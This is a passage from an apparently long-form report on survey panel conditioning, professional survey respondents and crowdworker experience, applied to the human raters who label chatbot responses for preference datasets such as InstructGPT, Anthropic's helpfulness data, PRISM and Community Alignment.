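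The trained respondents had seen those three questions before in the same words, and people who had answered a question more often were more likely to say yes. Once the analysis controlled for the number of times each person had answered, the gap between the panels was no longer significant. Years of panel membership made no significant difference. The number of times people answered was not randomly assigned, and those who took part most regularly would tend to have answered most often. Still, adding controls for income, occupation, health and household hardly changed the results, so dropout is unlikely to explain the gaps.

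These questions rely on people's own reports of whether they know a term. Someone who remembers campylobacter only from last year's questionnaire can honestly say she has heard of it. Repetition made the terms familiar but may have taught people little about food poisoning.

Reports of behaviour can change more than the Dutch results suggest. Amaya and colleagues asked all members of Pew's panel about news in November 2019. They then randomly chose 1,000 members to receive no more questions about news until August 2020, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it in the meantime. In August, 57% of the smaller group said they followed government and public affairs most of the time, compared with 50% of the larger one.

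The researchers think the lower figure probably reflects more honest answers, because people tend to exaggerate good habits until they trust the interviewer. They concede that fatigue or a wish to finish quickly could also explain it. The experiment had no independent record of how much news people followed, so it cannot show which explanation is right. It does show that asking a question more often can move the answer by seven points in under a year.

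Amaya and colleagues checked voting against public records, which don't depend on people's honesty. In 2014, 68% of that year's recruits voted, compared with 62 to 64% of people who joined the panel later. In 2016 and 2018, the 2014 recruits voted at about the same rate as people who had not yet joined.

Voter registration is a rare case in which the sizes of selection and conditioning can be compared. In October 2018, 76% of that year's recruits said they were registered, compared with 79 to 82% of people who had joined earlier. The researchers suspect that membership prompts some people to register, which may have added 3 to 6 points. But the panel also attracted people who were already more likely to be registered. The US Census Bureau put registration among adult citizens at 67%, which is somewhat too low because it counts people who didn't answer as unregistered. Selection therefore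 added up to 9 points, probably more than membership did.

### Attitudes and preferences

Asking people about their well-established attitudes seems unlikely to change them. Amaya and colleagues made 20 comparisons of party identification between people who had joined the panel in different years and found no significant differences. Most Americans have already thought about the two main parties before being surveyed, so the questions give them little new to think about.

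In *Panel conditioning in difficult attitudinal questions*, Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel compared trained and novice respondents on attitudes and preferences that take some effort to work out. Novices said "don't know" significantly more often, but the preferences people did express did not differ systematically between the two groups. Experience apparently made people more willing to give an opinion without shifting their opinions in a common direction.

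Many rating interfaces have no "don't know" option. On a scale without ties, a novice who can't decide has to pick a reply, perhaps almost at random, while a veteran may feel able to choose. Their choices would then differ in consistency even if both favoured the same reply on average.

According to Toepoel and colleagues, Sturgis and colleagues found that panel members' answers to attitude questions became more reliable and stable over time, and that the members became more opinionated and more interested in social and political issues. *Panel conditioning and scale reliability* describes a test, on a British household panel, of the related idea that political questions prompt people to reflect and so make their opinions more consistent with one another.

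A survey's overall result can stay the same while individual respondents' answers become much more predictable. Suppose half the respondents say yes to a question in both January and June. In January, many are undecided and might answer differently a day later. By June, each has settled on an answer and repeats it every time. Cornesse and colleagues point out that the evidence from Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith is observational, so it can't establish that the questions made people's answers more predictable.

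If rating did make people's tastes more stable, additional labels from the same person would become less informative. In the earlier example of 40 contractors, if lasting differences between raters accounted for 10% of the variation instead of 5%, the labels would be as informative as about 400 independent ones instead of about 780. Nobody has shown that rating chatbots has this effect, but a developer who looked only for changes in the average preference would miss it.

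The German pandemic experiment shows that intensive questioning can also change the average answer. Cornesse and colleagues ran 112 tests on answers to the panel's regular surveys, and five differences remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Four concerned COVID-19 and the fifth feelings of depression, which the weekly surveys had also covered.

People in the weekly group felt less personally threatened by the virus, by 0.81 points on an 11-point scale, but their general concern about it was 0.22 points higher on a four-point scale. Their support for increasing the powers of German states in a pandemic was 0.47 points higher on an 11-point scale, and this difference appeared more than a year after the weekly surveys ended. The main comparison included invited people only if they had answered at least one weekly survey, which slightly weakens the protection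 of random assignment.

Before the correction, 21 of the 112 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about six. Cornesse and colleagues think most of the 21 are false alarms. But 36% of the tests were significant for questions that mentioned COVID-19, compared with 21% for other questions the weekly surveys had covered and 11% for unrelated questions. Chance wouldn't normally produce this pattern, although false alarms can cluster because people's answers to related questions tend to move together. The strict correction may therefore have discarded some real effects, most likely on subjects the weekly surveys had covered.

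A broader review, *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies* (Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff, 2020), found smaller effects. It combined 154 comparisons between experienced and new respondents from 19 reports on sensitive subjects such as drug use. On average, the two groups differed very little in attitudes or behaviour, and the differences were not statistically significant. Effects were no larger after more interviews, but they were smaller when the gaps between interviews were longer. Only 38 of the comparisons concerned attitudes, and averaging can hide studies with effects in opposite directions.

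### Care and effort

A rater who satisfices gives labels that only weakly reflect her taste. In *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) tested whether answering the same questions repeatedly makes satisficing more common. They used a German opt-in panel, which is closer than a probability panel to the source of many academic preference labels. One randomly assigned group received the same questions in all six survey rounds, while another received them only in the last.

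The researchers measured respondents' shortcuts by randomly varying how they presented a question. In the first round, 78% of respondents said that the state should be responsible for providing adequate housing when that option came first, compared with 50% when it came last. The 28-point gap reflects the order of the options, because the two groups were otherwise alike.

By the sixth round the gap was 14 points, but this is weak evidence that people had become more careful. Across six such questions and five later rounds, only one of the 30 comparisons with the first round was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. In the last round, people seeing the questions for the sixth time took shortcuts about as often as people seeing them for the first time.

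Between 36% and 47% of participants had dropped out by then, depending on the group. Kraemer and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the full sample and those who stayed took shortcuts, so dropout probably didn't hide a change. But they warn that members of a commercial panel have usually taken many surveys already, so any decline in care may have happened before the experiment started.

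Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study*, compared three groups who had joined a probability panel at different times and found some effects of longer experience. The most experienced group was 6 percentage points more likely to speed through the questionnaire than the least experienced, and also more likely to refuse to answer sensitive questions. They were no more likely to choose the first option or say "don't know". Experienced people also answered faster when the researchers controlled for speeding, presumably because of practice.

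Speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. In the Dutch comparison, trained respondents finished the questionnaire in an average of 436 seconds and new ones in 576, but the two groups gave similar answers to the attitude questions.

The same Dutch researchers also ran three experiments on the layout of web surveys. Their working paper, *Design Effects in Web Surveys*, reports that trained respondents took the first acceptable option more often, while fresh respondents reacted more strongly to wording and visual cues. But the published version, *Effects of design in web surveys* by Toepoel, Das and Van Soest, found little evidence that experience influences how people answer, although trained respondents still seemed more prone to satisficing.

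When comparing chatbot replies, raters who habitually pick the first acceptable one would favour whichever they read first. If the interface shuffles the replies, this habit adds noise without favouring warm or blunt ones. Shuffling would not remove the bias if raters habitually picked the longer reply because it looks thorough, and none of these experiments tested for anything like that habit.

### From survey questions to chatbot replies

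Choosing between the warm and blunt replies to someone panicking about a presentation is most like answering a difficult attitude question. Neither task has a correct answer, and the rater or survey respondent may have no opinion until asked. If the comparison holds, experience would make raters' choices more settled but would rarely change which reply they prefer on average.

However, part of the task is closer to a knowledge question. A rater who has seen the same closing note about consulting a clinician fifty times recognises it, much as the trained Dutch respondents recognised the word campylobacter. If she dislikes the note because she recognises it, her dislike depends on a kind of learning that repetition clearly produces. This mechanism is a guess, since the survey experiments measured whether people recognised a term, not whether they had tired of it.

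Survey respondents resemble professional raters least in how many times they repeat the task. Trained respondents in the Dutch study had answered the same knowledge question at most four times before. The German opt-in experiment repeated its questions six times, and Pew's experiment added six surveys on news. If the InstructGPT prompts had been split evenly, each contractor would have received 825.

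Panel members answer a great many questions. Pew collects more than 15 million data points a year from about 13,000 people, or roughly 1,150 each. A Dutch panel member who never missed a week would have completed nearly 350 questionnaires in six years and eight months. Their attitudes don't seem to have changed as a result, which is reasonable evidence that answering questions doesn't generally change people's opinions. But the questions covered many subjects, while a rater makes the same kind of judgement every time, often about outputs from the same family of models.

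The finding by Burgard and colleagues that more interviews did not strengthen conditioning is little reassurance here, because in about half of their comparisons the experienced group had taken part only once before. Such data would not show an effect that takes a hundred repetitions to develop. Their finding about gaps between interviews is more worrying, since panels usually wait weeks or months between surveys, while a rater may see the next pair of replies within minutes. The German opt-in experiment found no difference between monthly and three-monthly surveys, but neither schedule resembles a day of rating.

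Raters can also get bored with the text they are judging. A rater who is bored with warm openings has a direct reason to choose the blunt reply, whereas being bored with a questionnaire about pensions gives a survey respondent no reason to want lower pensions. Raters also work under instructions about what makes a good response, while pollsters try not to reveal which answer they would like.

The two fields also need different standards for what counts as a small effect. A survey researcher can reasonably ignore a shift from 50% to 52%. In the earlier two-response calculation with a penalty weight of 0.1, the same shift in labels would raise the share of the time a chatbot gives the favoured response from 50% to 69%. Even the large German experiment could easily have missed a two-point shift, because with groups of 5,598 and 799 people, a difference on an evenly divided yes-or-no question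 has to reach nearly 4 points to be distinguishable from chance.

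## Observational studies of people who take surveys for income

The panels in those experiments control how often they invite their members. Other people answer surveys for hours a day on any site that pays. These professional respondents are survey research's closest equivalent to professional raters, and on opt-in platforms they may be the same people.

People who take surveys for income were not randomly assigned to do so, so their answers could differ from other people's because of selection, conditioning or both. Hillygus, Jackson and Young (2014), in *Professional respondents in non-probability online panels*, distinguish panels that recruit professionals from panels that create them. They add that researchers usually measure both by counting surveys, which makes them hard to tell apart.

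### Counting professionals from their browsing records

For two decades, researchers estimated the number of professional survey takers by asking people how many surveys they took. Professionals may report fewer surveys than they took if they suspect that researchers don't want them. A team of political scientists and communication researchers therefore collected web browsing records from three US samples. They recruited one through Facebook advertisements in 2018, one from YouGov's opt-in panel that year, and one in 2019 from Lucid, which gathers respondents from many other suppliers. The records covered two to three months and more than 96 million web visits.

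The researchers counted visits to questionnaires and to sites where people sign up for surveys, choose them or collect rewards. They identified these sites from a published list of survey software, from the word "survey" in web addresses, and by having assistants classify the most visited sites by hand. They tried four definitions of a professional: someone who made more than 100 survey visits per day online, someone for whom survey sites accounted for more than half of their visits, someone who spent more than half their browsing time on those sites, and anyone who met any of these criteria.

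| | Facebook | YouGov | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 707 | 957 | 2,222 |
| Share of all web visits that went to survey sites | 10.2% | 23.9% | 54.6% |
| Professionals, lowest estimate | 1.7% | 7.6% | 34.7% |
| Professionals, by any of the criteria | 11.9% | 16.6% | 71.4% |

The people in the Lucid sample visited survey sites about nine times as often as they visited Google. Even the lowest estimates differ twentyfold between Facebook and Lucid, so a researcher's choice of supplier largely determines how many professionals are in the sample. The records also showed that members of one panel took surveys through its competitors, so a panel that limits how often its members take part doesn't limit their total experience.

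These estimates depend on who agreed to share their records. About 30% of the people who started the Facebook survey agreed, as did 16% of those who started the Lucid survey. YouGov's records came from members who had already installed tracking software. The researchers weighted the people who shared their records to match the combined group of sharers and non-sharers on age, gender, education, ethnicity and, for Lucid and YouGov, political views. They still had to assume that, after weighting, professionals were as common among people who kept their records private as among those who shared them.

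The assumption could easily be wrong. Lucid respondents could earn up to $25 for their records, which would appeal most to people already taking surveys for money. The estimates would then be too high. If donors included more professionals, they should have dropped out of later surveys less often, but in the YouGov sample they didn't, which gives some reassurance.

The researchers also recalculated the lowest estimates without the assumption. The share of professionals fell to about 1% for Facebook, just under 5% for YouGov and about 20% for Lucid. These figures are close to what we would get if professionals were half as common among non-donors as among donors. Even lower values are possible. If no one who refused to share records on Lucid was a professional, the share there would be only about 5.5%.

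Professionals also complete far more surveys each than other people do. Hillygus and colleagues cite a 2006 finding by comScore, a market research company, that fewer than 1% of the members of the ten largest US online panels completed 34% of the questionnaires. A single survey normally counts each person once, so this imbalance affects the industry's overall output more than any one result. But when a preference dataset lets people label as much as they like, a few prolific raters can supply a large share of its labels.

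### Who takes surveys for a living

On Lucid, professionals were older, better educated and more often white than other respondents, although only the age difference held under every definition of a professional. They were also more conservative and more interested in politics. On YouGov, professionals knew less about politics and followed it less, and they felt more warmly towards the party they opposed. The researchers found no consistent profile across the samples, but they could have missed real differences because the Facebook and YouGov samples contained few professionals.

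Money appears more consistently as a motive. In *Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels*, Zhang, Antoun and colleagues (2019) used four US surveys from 2008 to 2011, each with about 2,400 people from opt-in panels. They sorted respondents into professionals, average respondents and novices by how many surveys they said they had completed and how many panels they belonged to. Professionals were the oldest group and the most likely to say they had joined mainly for money.

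Not everyone who takes surveys regularly does it for the money. In *Internet panels, professional respondents, and data quality*, Matthijsse, De Leeuw and Hox (2015) analysed 19 panels that together covered 90% of respondents in Dutch online market research. They used latent class analysis, which groups people by their patterns of answers, and found four types of respondent, ranging from professional to altruistic. Hillygus and colleagues describe an earlier version of the analysis in which professionals made up 17% of the sample.

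Market researchers have studied whether professionals also have different tastes, which matter more for reward models than their age or income. Hillygus and colleagues review this work, much of which appeared in company reports and conference papers. One team found that people who belonged to several panels drank less wine, smoked more and owned more pets than people who belonged to one. Another compared very active respondents with others on 3,054 measures and found significant differences on 4.6% of them, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

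Of the tasks studied, reacting to new products is the most similar to judging chatbot replies, but the findings conflict. One study found that professionals were harder to impress, while another found that they expressed more interest in buying. Experienced respondents may have seen too many product descriptions to be excited by another, or they may have learned that enthusiasm pleases the client. Neither study followed people from their first survey, so neither can show whether experience changed their reactions.

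### Whether professionals answer carefully

People paid per survey earn more per hour if they put less effort into each one. Critics of opt-in panels therefore expect professional respondents to satisfice, giving answers that are just good enough, and so damage the data.

Hansen, Bilgen and Dutwin (2023) treat frequent survey participation as a sign of poor data in *Research on “Professional Respondents” in Nonprobability Panels*, written for NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In 2022 they asked 5,855 opt-in panelists and 3,331 members of a probability panel how many surveys they had completed in the past 30 days. The median was 10 for the opt-in panelists and 3 for the probability panel, but their figures don't measure how well anyone answered. NORC runs AmeriSpeak, the probability panel in the comparison, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

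They cite Hillygus and colleagues as evidence that opt-in panelists know less about politics and hold more extreme views than the public. But Hillygus and colleagues found that their opt-in sample knew more about politics than the public, and that its most frequent survey-takers held less extreme views than the others in the sample.

Cornesse and Blom (2020), in *Response Quality in Nonprobability and Probability-based Online Panels*, offer better evidence for the critics. In 2015 they gave the same questionnaire to seven opt-in and three probability panels in Germany. They looked for straightlining, which means choosing the same or nearly the same answer for every item in a grid. In the opt-in panels, 13.4% of people did this, compared with 6.5% in the probability panels. But opt-in panelists left slightly fewer questions unanswered, and they were no more likely to pick an option just because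 it was in the visual middle of the scale. The study compared whole panels, so it cannot show whether the professionals in them were the ones who straightlined.

The browsing records let the researchers compare professionals with non-professionals. The typical professional finished the researchers' own survey 6.9% faster than the typical non-professional on Lucid, 13.4% faster on Facebook and 18.7% faster on YouGov. On Lucid this saved less than a minute and a half. Professionals also straightlined (gave the same answer to a series of questions) more often in all three samples, but the difference was statistically significant only on YouGov and only under one definition of a professional.

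The researchers also compared people's answers to the same questions in successive surveys. Inattentive people should contradict themselves more often, but across more than 200 questions, professionals were no less consistent than others. Two experiments within the Lucid survey also had similar effects on both groups. The researchers conclude that professionals pay at least as much attention as other people. Consistency is limited evidence of attention, though, because someone who always picks the first option is also consistent.

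Overall, professionals were not noticeably more consistent than other respondents, which is also evidence against the idea that answering many surveys settles people's opinions.

Studies that relied on people's own reports of their experience also found little sign of careless professionals. Zhang and colleagues found that novices gave the most low-quality answers. Panels discard data from people who fail trap questions, and bored newcomers can leave, so the professionals may be the careful people who remain, and practice doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Matthijsse and colleagues concluded that professionals are not a great threat to data quality.

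Hillygus and colleagues studied about 1,000 YouGov panelists who took a long political survey around the 2010 US congressional elections. Frequent survey-takers reported more effort, dropped out less between the two rounds and were no more likely to give the same answer to every item in a set. But they skipped more questions, said "don't know" more often and typed more meaningless answers into text boxes. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers accounted for political knowledge, which suggests that these respondents often didn't know the answer.

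Repeat participation is a more serious problem. The browsing team checked eleven survey platforms for people who returned to the same questionnaire at least an hour later. In the Lucid sample, 71.5% of people did so at least once, compared with 26.7% in the Facebook sample and 15.3% in the YouGov sample. Among YouGov panelists who spent more than half their browsing time on survey sites, the figure was 69.2%, compared with 8.2% for the rest. Professionals open more questionnaires, so they have more chances to return to one, but they also returned to a larger share of those they opened.

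The records show attempts rather than completed duplicates. Some of these people may have been finishing a questionnaire they had started, and the platforms may have blocked others. Even careful duplicate answers matter for a reward model, because they count one person's preferences twice.

All these data predate chatbots that could fill in a questionnaire for the respondent. Conditions on particular platforms have also changed. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, set out to show that Mechanical Turk data were poor by giving people pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk".

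### Crowdworkers who have seen the experiment before

A professional respondent may have answered hundreds of surveys without seeing the same question twice. Workers on Mechanical Turk can have more specific experience, because psychologists have given the same puzzles and games to the same pool of workers for years. *Online panels in social science research* explains that members of ordinary panels also complete many studies, but that these rarely contain the materials psychologists use in basic research.

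Researchers pooled records from 132 academic studies on the platform, covering 16,408 responses from 7,498 workers. The busiest 1% of workers supplied 11% of the responses, and the busiest 10% supplied 41%. In the researchers' later survey of 300 workers, the busiest were more likely to be working alone and less likely to be watching television or chatting online. They also remembered taking part in more of the standard experiments.

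The same researchers tested the effects of this familiarity. They gave 100 workers a well-known set of puzzles that measure whether people stop to check their first thought. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. The workers also solved new puzzles with the same structure.

Workers who had completed more studies did better on the familiar puzzles (a correlation of 0.23) but not on the new ones (0.04). They had apparently learned the old puzzles without becoming more reflective. Experience also made no difference to how well workers did on checks for random answering. An attentive, honest worker can therefore still give a misleading answer because she has seen the question before.

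Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of repetition directly in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*. People who had completed 12 experimental tasks repeated them a few days, a week or a month later. Because the study compared the same people at two times, selection is an unlikely explanation for a change. The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* reports that the average effect of the experimental manipulations fell by about a quarter, from 0.82 to 0.63 standard deviations. It fell most when people saw a different version of the task the second time.

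Someone who has seen both versions can work out what the experimenter is comparing, and may adjust her answer. But Chandler and colleagues had no direct evidence for this or any other mechanism. Practice, further thought between sessions and a wish to perform in a certain way could all have contributed.

Repetition doesn't always have this effect. Another team repeated nine classic experiments on perception, memory and language with the same Mechanical Turk workers three or four days apart. People often responded faster the second time, but the effects were as large as before, whether or not the materials had changed. In these experiments each person went through every condition, and the purpose was hard to guess. Repetition therefore seems most likely to change answers when people can see what a task is about and choose how to respond. This is the case when raters compare two chatbot replies,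 since they know they are judging the replies and can decide what to reward.

*Tapped out or barely tapped?* observes that few studies have shown an effect of earlier exposure on Mechanical Turk workers, despite many theoretical reasons to expect one. One well-known example turned out to be weaker than it first appeared. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published experiments with a game in which four people each decide how much of a sum of money to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping everything.

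Rand and colleagues reported that people contributed more in cooperation games when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait. They inferred that many people are cooperative by instinct and become selfish when they think. In later studies on Mechanical Turk, the effect shrank. Rand and colleagues suggested that workers who had played such games before had learned to distrust their generous instinct. If so, experience would have changed a social preference, which is much closer to a rater's taste than knowing the answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

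However, the effect may never have existed. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* reports three experiments on Mechanical Turk. Of their eight comparisons, four favoured the hypothesis, three went against it and one showed no difference. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) then combined new experiments from 21 laboratories, with 3,596 participants in total. People under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, which is practically no difference.

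The replication also showed how the original result could have arisen. About 66% of the people under time pressure took too long, while only 7.5% of the others answered too soon. When Bouwmeester and colleagues left out everyone who broke the time limit, as the original analysis had done, a gap of 10.4 points appeared. Slow deciders tend to contribute less, so removing them from the time-pressure group leaves a more generous group. Rand's 2016 review of 51 studies, which used various methods to encourage intuitive or careful decisions, still found a positive link between intuitive decisions and contributions in games like this one. But if time pressure has no effect, the apparent decline in its effect on Mechanical Turk is poor evidence that experience changed anyone's instincts.

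### Careful answers can still be unrepresentative

Careless raters and careful raters with unusual tastes affect a reward model in different ways. Suppose ordinary users would choose the warm reply to the panicking speaker 60% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from raters who click at random, the warm reply wins 58% of the comparisons. If that fifth comes instead from attentive raters who choose the warm reply only 30% of the time, it wins 54%.

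Random clicking can weaken the majority's preference but can't reverse it. Even if 80% of the labels were random, the warm reply would still win 52% of the time. The attentive raters would reverse the result if they supplied more than a third of the labels. They would also pass every quality check in the studies above, because they read both replies, take their time and give the same answer when asked again.

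Professional respondents seem to differ from other people in ways that such tests miss. *The consequences of personality biases in online panels for measuring public opinion* (Valentino, Zhirkov and colleagues, 2020) found that people who had completed more surveys scored lower on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a taste for new ideas. Low openness could plausibly make a rater prefer a conventional reply to an inventive one without making their answers careless, although the study was about public opinion, not writing.

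These differences can also make a sample more representative. In the survey that Hillygus and colleagues analysed, 76% of people who had taken at least five surveys in the past four weeks said they had voted, compared with 95% of the rest. A large government survey put turnout among eligible citizens at 45.5%. The frequent survey-takers were also less interested in politics and more often described themselves as moderate. Hillygus and colleagues suspect that this group took part for the money and the others because they liked politics. Removing the frequent survey-takers would have made the sample even less like the public.

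Similarly, volunteers who rate chatbots are probably more interested in them than most people are, while paid raters may not be. A developer who replaced professionals with volunteers could swap one unusual set of tastes for another.

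## What published datasets reveal about their raters

Survey-takers are only a stand-in for the people who label chatbot responses. Some research teams have described their own raters, and a few have published every preference label with a code identifying the rater. These records show how unevenly raters share the work and how much training laboratories give them before using their labels.

Two of the best-documented groups of raters appear in papers from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues described the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described the crowdworkers who produced Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

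Later teams recruited more widely. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used the survey platform Prolific to find people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) hired raters in five countries during 2025 for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
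|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 | At least 143 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Work per rater | About 825 prompts on average | Very uneven | Median of 19 comparisons | Median of 67 comparisons |
| Pay | 17 of 19 surveyed called it fair | By task or by hour, above California's minimum wage | £9 an hour | $28 to $90 an hour |
| Screening | Test that included agreement with researchers | Spot checks of writing | Adult English speakers | Training tasks and attention tests |
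| Instructions | Detailed and revised over time | Broad, with worked examples | No definition of a good response | Personal opinion only |
| Background recorded | Anonymous survey | Anonymous survey | Profile linked to each rating | Profile including education and politics |

### How much the busiest raters supplied

When Bai and colleagues chose which crowdworkers to keep, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. The finished dataset held about 162,000 comparisons. If those 20 supplied the same share of it, they averaged about 6,500 labels each, and by the calculation given earlier, the whole dataset is no more informative about general taste than one labeled by about 31 equally busy raters.

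The size of the full group is less certain. Zhang and colleagues list 115 raters for this dataset, but that is only the number of general workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey. Another 28 workers from a favoured "select" group also answered it, so there were at least 143 raters if nobody replied twice.

About half the select workers came from Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and half from Upwork, where Anthropic could pay by the hour. Paying by the task encouraged quick conversations, and the Mechanical Turk workers also chose to do more of them. In a typical week they supplied 80 to 85% of the select group's comparisons, which gave them four to six times as much influence on the reward model as the Upwork workers.

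The select workers were also younger. Only three of the 28 were 45 or older, compared with 45 of the 115 general workers. The general workers mostly tried to provoke harmful responses, so the helpfulness labels probably came mainly from the younger group.

Kirk and colleagues avoided this imbalance in PRISM by asking every participant for six conversations. Workload therefore hardly varies, which makes PRISM a poor source of evidence about experienced raters. But participants also reported how often they used chatbots. In late 2023, 7% said every day and 21% said every week, so researchers can compare heavy chatbot users with other participants.

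Raters for Community Alignment could do different amounts of work, and a long tail of them completed far more than the median of 26 conversations, up to a maximum of 249. Each conversation had at most four turns, with one comparison per turn, so the busiest rater supplied at most 996 of the 233,319 comparisons, or 0.4%. The mean of about 65 comparisons per rater is close to the median of 67, which also suggests that no small group dominated. The published labels include a code for each rater, so anyone can calculate the exact shares. Anthropic's published labels lack these codes, so the 80% figure depends on the researchers' own account.

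### How a laboratory shapes its raters

A laboratory first influences raters' choices by deciding whom to hire. To select raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI had candidates rank chatbot responses and flag sensitive text, then compared their answers with the researchers' own. The researchers also graded candidates' written responses to delicate prompts and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Ouyang and colleagues used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the rankings and the flagging, and a grade of 6 out of 7 for the writing.

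Anthropic chose crowdworkers by reading samples of their conversations rather than by measuring agreement. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge responses well. When they later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two matched only about 63% of the time.

One research team tried having workers review one another's conversations, but found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. Workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores, because it is less clear which of two responses to a hard question is better. A laboratory that dismisses raters for disagreeing may therefore lose those who ask the hardest questions.

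Whether a developer should select raters who agree with its designers depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that selecting this way makes sense if raters are there to extend the designers' own judgement to more examples. If the developer wants raters to reflect a community's standards, removing people who disagree with the designers defeats the purpose.

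For *Safe RLHF* (2023), researchers checked at least 10% of each batch of labels from their vendor and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. That is a demanding standard for matters of taste. When OpenAI's researchers judged summaries in an earlier project, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Safety labels may have clearer answers, but where they don't, raters can reach 90% only by learning what the researchers would choose.

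Clients state their preferences more openly in written guidelines for raters. In its longer instructions, Anthropic told raters that helping someone in a difficult personal situation might involve empathy, while someone with a practical request just wants a concise response. A rater could be following this advice in picking either reply to the panicking speaker, the warm one for its empathy or the blunt one for its concision. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations listed avoiding "overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. In either case, a taste for short answers among experienced raters could have come from the client.

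The instructions given to labellers may affect how the finished chatbot answers. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and then listed several outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty. They didn't train a second model on labels collected without that instruction to test this.

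Raters continue to learn after they start. OpenAI answered its contractors' questions in a shared chat room and rewrote the instructions as the project went on. Anthropic messaged its select workers daily on Slack and discussed difficult cases with them. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset labelled by 70 full-time workers, the vendor and the researchers talked almost every day for two months. They had disagreed about whether a harmless response also had to be correct, and about how a chatbot should discuss gun control. The researchers concluded that their original criteria had been too simple.

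A rater who stays for months receives far more of the client's guidance than one who stays for a day. If their choices differ, the cause could be that guidance, repeated rating, or something else.

In a new comparison of several models, Bai and colleagues found smaller differences between the models' ratings than in an earlier experiment. They had changed how the models generated text, which might explain the result. They also suggested that the mix of workers had changed, or that the workers had come to expect more after talking mostly to better models. The data can't separate these last two explanations, the first of which is selection and the second a change in the raters themselves.

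Finally, a laboratory decides which labels to keep. Anthropic discarded every comparison in which the rater chose the weakest preference available. If newcomers are less sure of their opinions, as some of the survey experiments suggest, this rule removed a larger share of their labels than of the veterans' labels.

### Asking for personal opinions only

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the client's preferences out of the Community Alignment dataset. They told raters to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. Raters judged responses to prompts the researchers had prepared, then started their own conversations about work, religion, family, politics or anything else important to them. At each turn they chose the best of four responses.

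The raters worked through a data-labelling vendor, which set their hourly pay by country and education. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, well above PRISM's £9. The data were collected in two waves, the first in April and May 2025 and the second in September and October.

The researchers still screened for effort. Everyone first completed ten training tasks, some of which contained an attention test. For example, a prompt might ask for an essay for a school science project, and three of the four responses would be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Anyone who failed two tests had to leave. Raters also explained their choices in writing, and auditors graded samples of the explanations. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks.

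This screening tests whether a person reads the responses and can justify a choice, so it shouldn't directly favour any particular taste. It could indirectly, because raters had to write their explanations in English even when judging responses in Hindi or Italian. In the full sample, half the French raters and 42% of the Americans had at least some graduate education. Because of the training, everyone in the main dataset had also already judged at least ten conversations.

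The researchers aimed to match the people who use generative AI in each country, who are closer to a chatbot's actual audience than the general public is. They missed that target in several ways. In India, 69% of raters were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and they made up 4% to 12% of each country's raters. In the second wave, the team recruited more people from groups that the first had missed. They then picked 2,215 raters who roughly matched the targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't also balance education.

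Even a balanced group of raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues found that opinions about good answers varied widely within each country, for example between religious and secular advice. Yet when they sampled sets of four ordinary chatbot responses, 60 to 80% of the sets contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put security first. For Community Alignment, they therefore had a model write responses with deliberately different values. This makes the dataset useful for studying disagreements over values, but less useful for learning whether people prefer headings to plain prose.

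Asking for opinions also produces labels that are hard to reproduce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small dataset for which 87 people were told to compare chatbot responses by overall preference. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

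Three days is too short for tastes to change much, so many of the reversals probably came from people who had no firm preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked. To show that months of rating changed someone's choices, researchers would have to allow for how much those choices vary within a week.

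### Whether other raters would have chosen the same

Labellers who hadn't taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labellers did. The unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones. Selecting people who agreed with the researchers evidently hadn't produced an unusually uniform team.

But the same vendors supplied both sets, so any taste that leads people to become raters, or that vendors favour, would appear in both, and comparing them would not reveal it. Nineteen of the contractors answered a demographic survey. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each.

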